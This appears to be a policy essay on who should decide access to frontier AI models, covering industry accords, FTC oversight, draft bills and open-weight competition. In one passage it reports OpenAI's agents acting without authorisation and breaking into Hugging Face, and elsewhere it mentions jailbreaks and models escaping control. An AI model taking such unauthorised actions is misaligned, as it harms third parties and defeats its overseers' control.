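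According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

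The board committee is the most promising of these for catching a dangerous approval, because directors can question executives and replace them. It is poorly suited to helping anyone outside the company, because directors owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the business affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. The board doesn't have to reply to a researcher who complains about being refused access.

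The accord also has no penalty of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its controls concern how models behave, so a company could satisfy all four layers without reviewing any refusal of access. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but an agreement in those meetings on which customers to refuse could break competition law.

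In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but notes that it does not address the government's own role. The accord therefore does not help customers in a case like the June order.

The Dumfries House Principles, a newer agreement, have much the same limits. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the principles in December. A British foundation drafted the ten commitments to "human-centred" AI after a meeting with King Charles III.

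### The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general

Londoño suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce the companies' public commitments. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that promises an independent audit but never arranges one may be deceiving its customers. The same reasoning could apply to access. OpenAI claims to use objective criteria, so evidence that it secretly favoured its business partners might support a deception case. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it would normally seek an order against the practice and could ask for penalties if the company broke the order.

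The FTC is already investigating both leading companies, though not over access. In October it sent them legally binding demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Unlike refused applicants and most outside evaluators, the FTC can make a company produce records it would rather keep private. If the records covered vetting, the inquiry could reveal how often the companies approve dangerous users.

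But the FTC isn't independent enough to review decisions in which the White House took part. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House task force on AI. The task force's vice chair has endorsed export controls against companies that don't cooperate. An AI company that had annoyed the administration might reasonably wonder whether an FTC inquiry was meant to protect consumers or to punish the company.

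State attorneys general don't answer to the president. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it broke consumer protection law. They can act without a federal AI law, but consumer law is better suited to misleading claims and unsafe products than to a refusal to sell.

### Congress and whistleblowers

Congress can question both companies and officials, so it is the best available forum when they blame each other. When members of the House wrote to Lutnick in June, they had to rely on his willingness to answer. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could also demand the unpublished review framework or the list of trusted partners. It can't order a company to restore an account, and a hearing months later won't help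 a business that has already closed. A hearing would mainly affect later decisions, if officials expected to have to explain those in public.

All of these bodies depend on people telling them what to investigate. SB 53 protects some employees who do so. Frontier developers may not punish staff responsible for handling critical safety risks for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

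Federal protection is less certain. The Future of Privacy Forum found employee whistleblower protections in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, but the FRONTIER Act they introduced in July has no such section. Even California's law mainly covers access that is granted too freely. An employee who believed her company was giving a dangerous model to careless customers might qualify for protection. An employee in vetting who believed the company was turning away small security firms to please its larger partners probably would not, because she would have no catastrophic risk to report.

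## The arguments over who should decide

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that somebody must sometimes refuse or withdraw access to a frontier model, but they disagree about who should make the final decision. The main candidates are the companies, the president's officials, and courts applying a law passed by Congress. Others care less about who holds the power than about limiting it or making access as wide as possible. The same person or company can hold several of these views. Anthropic, for example, chooses who may use Mythos but also wants a law that would let the government overrule it. The views conflict when a company and a government disagree about the same model, as they did in June.

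### Leaving it to the companies

Some proposals leave the final decision with the developer. Under a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, an outside evaluator could not block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" within the industry, AP reports.

The case for company control has three premises:

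1. A developer understands its model better than anyone outside does.
2. It can act fastest, because it runs the servers.
3. It will use its knowledge and speed to protect other people as well as itself.

In its June statement, Anthropic based its argument on how much it knew and how quickly it could act. It had worked with governments and outside testers for thousands of hours to try to break Fable 5's safeguards, and it monitored use so that it could quickly shut down a successful attack. An official with a report about one jailbreak knows much less. But a company can have the relevant facts and still misread them. One OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised activity by the company's agents weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but managers didn't grasp its significance. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP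 that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

The premise about protecting other people is the weakest, because a company doesn't bear all the harm its customers cause. Suppose a new customer would bring in $2 million of profit, but there is a 1% chance that someone there will use the model to cause $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so someone who counted everybody's losses would probably refuse. If courts would make the company pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $1 million, so it can expect to profit by saying yes. Fuller liability would bring the company's interest closer to the public's without giving the decision to the government.

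Commercial interest can also make companies too eager to restrict other people's models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who finds it suspicious that American companies are asking to slow frontier AI development just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them. She thinks they have real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute also considers many of their views sincere but warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Warnings from companies with mixed motives can still be true, but somebody without a stake in the outcome should be able to check them.

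### Leaving it to the president

Supporters of executive control argue that the president's officials can act at once on secret intelligence about customers, which they can't always share with a developer without exposing a source. They also argue that if a model helps an enemy attack the country, voters will blame the president, not the developer's safety team.

It is hard to tell how often secret intelligence changes a decision about access. In June, the jailbreak that led to the order came from Amazon's researchers, and no public evidence shows that secret intelligence added to it. The reported worry about Mythos partners with links to China fits the argument better, because a developer can't easily find out who controls a foreign company. Such intelligence is a better reason to exclude a particular customer than to take a model away from everyone.

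The main objection is that a president could use these decisions to favour some companies and retaliate against others. This challenges the claim that the president answers for the decisions, because voters can't judge what they never hear about. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival, perhaps a rival in which his family has invested. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. A company that needs approval for its next product might give in without telling anyone.

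Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the Cato Institute, asks whether the June order treated companies equally. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had pointed out that other companies also offered models with advanced cyber capabilities. Frazier argues that if those capabilities justified the order, the administration should have been preparing letters to the other companies too. Officials say that only Anthropic had declined to fix or withdraw a model with a known jailbreak, which partly answers this argument. But outsiders can't check that answer without a published standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be.

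### Putting the decision under a statute

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to write that standard. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The government should be able to block some models, because the harm could fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Congress should set the criteria in advance, so that companies know what to do and officials can't pick favourites.
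3. A court should be able to check how officials apply the criteria.

*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) adds that this is a job for Congress and not just the states, because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published two days before the June order, proposed rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The framework also listed possible limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine. Under one, the agency could act only if there was a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation, or if the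 developer or an independent evaluator found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own view of the risk wouldn't be enough, and Amazon's report alone probably wouldn't have been either.

The framework came with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds partly address this criticism by exempting small developers. But in October, critics made nearly the opposite complaint.

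That month Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, and objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Even so, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done.

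The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. In June Anthropic had written that Congress shouldn't override such laws without a rigorous federal system in place. The company told lawmakers it would rewrite the provision because the wording wasn't precise enough. The episode shows why even people who agree with Anthropic that a law is needed may not want the company to draft it.

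| Proposal | Who could restrict a model | What the government would have to show | When a court would get involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | One of four kinds of incident has happened | After the order, if the company sues |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Mostly after a final order |
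| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control | Before any restriction |
| Center for American Progress's outline | The executive branch, temporarily | Left to Congress | Review of any restriction, with a possible override by Congress |

The Center's outline has one advantage over the Kill Switch Act. Its protections would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so officials couldn't avoid a judge by going back to export controls.

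Critics of a statute worry that courts are too slow. Suppose intruders are using a model to spread through hospital networks on a Saturday night. The secretary could issue a provisional order that evening under the FRONTIER Act, whereas officials would first have to persuade a judge under Anthropic's draft. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. But the intruders could keep working while officials prepared the evidence and the judge made sense of it.

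Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that a final order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. That prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent, but a provisional order could still expire before a judge saw the evidence. Anthropic's framework suggested a better approach to imminent risks, a provisional restriction that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. If that period were a week, officials could act on a Saturday night and a judge would still see the evidence soon after. A one-week limit would also have put the evidence for the June order before a court.

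The other worry is secrecy, because a company can't correct evidence it hasn't seen. Judges can read classified evidence in private, and the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary redact published findings. If Commerce had shown Amazon's report only to a judge, Anthropic couldn't have responded that weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws. A court should therefore be more willing to keep sources' names secret than technical claims about a model, which the developer is often best able to test.

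### Keeping government power narrow

The Cato Institute is more concerned with how much power the decision-makers have than with who they are. It argues that people use AI for many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects, and that no statute confines the government to the riskiest uses. Officials could therefore punish a company for speech they dislike by calling its model dangerous. Cato concludes that Congress should define the government's role as urgently as it defines the companies' duties.

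This danger has some basis in current policy. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission intends to pursue AI companies whose models it considers ideologically biased, on the grounds that the bias deceives consumers. The president has also issued an executive order against "woke AI", according to the Center for American Progress. Neither measure cut off access to a frontier model, but both show that the current administration cares about political bias in models' output.

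Frazier's essay argues more generally that people subject to a rule should be able to read it, that it should exist before they act, and that officials should have clear authority to apply it. He thinks the June order did badly on all three. The public heard about it from Anthropic rather than the government, hardly anyone had expected it, and export law may not cover AI models at all.

A serious objection to the claim that models carry speech is that an official who restricts a model because it can write code to attack a bank isn't objecting to the sermons it can also write. American courts are much more tolerant of rules aimed at harmful conduct than of rules aimed at opinions, so a judge could uphold an order against working attack code and still strike down a ban on a chatbot for criticising the president.

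That objection works best against an order limited to the dangerous capability. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom were not asking it about cybersecurity, and the June shutdown ended its help with essays and lesson plans as well as with attack code. The speech argument is therefore a good reason to make each order as precise as the technology allows, but a weaker reason to deny the government the power altogether.

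A narrow power also has drawbacks. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, acknowledges a trade-off between protecting speech and responding quickly. He wants a clear threshold of catastrophic risk and a judge to hear the case for any shutdown. But such a threshold can easily leave out the next emergency. In September, Semafor reported on an unpublished Senate proposal from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, which Cruz described as covering catastrophic risks from "biological or nuclear threats". If that is its full scope, the proposal wouldn't cover a cyberattack, even though hacking was behind most of the access disputes of 2026.

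The federal government may end up with only limited power over open-weight models, even if Congress wants more. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it only a narrow path to regulating them.

### Keeping access wide

Some people think restrictions matter less than they seem to, because rivals soon catch up. Sacks's remark about other companies' cyber capabilities supports this, though he also criticised Anthropic for putting its product ahead of safety, so he is not a straightforward advocate of open access. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* offers a fuller version. Its argument has three premises:

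1. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months.
2. If American companies don't publish good open models, users will choose Chinese ones.
3. American open models that pass a risk evaluation are safer for the country than dependence on Chinese models.

AI companies want Congress to protect them from competition law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The institute proposes that a company accepting this protection, known as a safe harbour, should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have judged the risk. This would not give everyone access to the most capable models. The institute admits that the published models would have to be better than the Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, and that few models may be both.

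There is good evidence that users choose Chinese open models. The institute reports that they made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. But it attributes their success largely to price, so limits on a model like Mythos probably explain little of it. The institute also gives reasons to worry about depending on Chinese models. In a June 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen, three out of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government.

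### How far behind open-weight models are

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September that open-weight competitors were just over four months behind leading American closed models, according to Tom's Hardware. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to the Manhattan Institute. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

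RUSI says the evidence for the widely cited claim that open models lag closed ones by months is open to challenge. It thinks closed models still have an advantage in reasoning about how to exploit a flaw, the hardest part of hacking. The lag on the most dangerous skill may therefore be longer than the average. But an attacker who can jailbreak a public hosted model doesn't have to wait for an open one.

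A few months of early access can help defenders a lot. Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected partners on 1 March 2027, and one of them finds a flaw in the software that controls water pumps. The manufacturer needs until the end of April to write a fix, and a water company can install it only during maintenance on 1 August. In the table, attackers are assumed to find the flaw as soon as they have an equally capable model.

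| When attackers get a comparable model | How long the water company is exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 March, because the developer releases it to everyone | Five months |
| 1 July, after a four-month lag | One month |
| 1 October, after a seven-month lag | Not at all |

If no partner examines the pump software, the restriction only postpones the attack, and the water company is no better prepared when the open model arrives. A delay is therefore more useful when many defenders can use the model in the meantime. This supports wide access among defenders, including those that vetting now wrongly rejects, rather than immediate access for everyone.

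Another weakness of the claim that rivals will catch up anyway is that access itself may help them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, offering Fable to the public helped Moonshot catch up sooner than it would have under a tighter release. Restricting only Mythos would not have prevented this, because the distillation he describes used the public model. His claim, though, comes from one side of a commercial and political rivalry.

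Publishing open weights carries an additional risk because an American developer can't recall the model and has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Publication adds little danger if a Chinese model with the same skills is already available, but much more if the American model is the first with those skills. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, evaluators could therefore allow open models to lead in skills such as translation but refuse to publish any that advance the state of the art in hacking.

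### What allied countries can claim

All of these answers were written mainly with Americans in mind, but many people who depend on the models live elsewhere. RUSI's commentary argues for giving other countries more of a say. The June order showed that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight, on grounds that their governments can't inspect. When European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit days later, they did not discuss the order. RUSI thinks decisions about who may use these models should go through processes that are shared, accountable and open to challenge.

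RUSI asks for a shared vocabulary of access levels, published criteria for when a government reviews a model, and published requirements for becoming a trusted partner. It also asks whether the 30 days of early access for US officials is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period they could negotiate. American officials could object that the United States can't consult dozens of governments in an emergency and is accountable for technology built on its territory. This would be a strong reply to a demand for a veto, but RUSI doesn't ask for one.

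RUSI contrasts the US arrangement with the European Commission's published powers under the AI Act. The comparison is fair on openness, but the Commission can't use those powers to make an American company keep serving Europeans after the US government has ordered it to stop.

Countries that can't get a say can reduce their dependence. RUSI reports that British companies including BAE Systems plan to help design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI doubts that sovereign projects will bring full independence. Open models are a more practical fallback because a country can keep its copies whatever a foreign government orders, but its defenders would be using tools that are months behind. RUSI warns Washington that heavy-handed control will push more countries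 towards Chinese models. That gives the United States a reason of its own to publish its criteria, even if it thinks it owes its allies nothing.

RUSI concedes that standards bodies usually move more slowly than governments worried about security. It suggests working through existing groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the network of national AI safety and security institutes, to agree on minimum disclosure first and formal standards later. None of these groups is yet responsible for government access. A useful first agreement could be small. For example, the United States could promise that whenever it restricts a model, it will tell allied governments why and whether their hospitals and power companies can keep using it.

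### The questions of fact that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a government owes to foreigners who rely on its companies. People also disagree because they have different expectations about the facts.

| Question | What would follow from one answer | What would follow from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers usually notice dangerous use, or dangerous behaviour by a model, before outsiders do? | If they do, companies should have more freedom to decide | If they don't, someone outside needs the power to step in |
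| How often do officials have secret information that would change an access decision? | If often, the executive needs a large role | If rarely, officials can justify most decisions with public evidence |
| Do officials treat comparable models from different companies alike? | If they do, broad discretion is less dangerous | If they don't, the case for strict criteria and court review is stronger |
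| Can judges assess technical and secret evidence within a day or two? | If they can, courts could approve restrictions in advance | If they can't, short provisional orders with quick review are safer |
| Can a developer block a dangerous capability without disrupting most other uses? | If it can, the government can act with little cost to speech | If it can't, the government should need a much graver threat to act |
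| How long do open-weight models take to match the most dangerous skills, and does restricting access slow them down? | If the lag is short whatever companies do, wide access costs little | If restrictions lengthen it, they buy useful time |
| How many defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model? | If many do, a staged release is worth the wait | If few do, it mostly postpones the harm |
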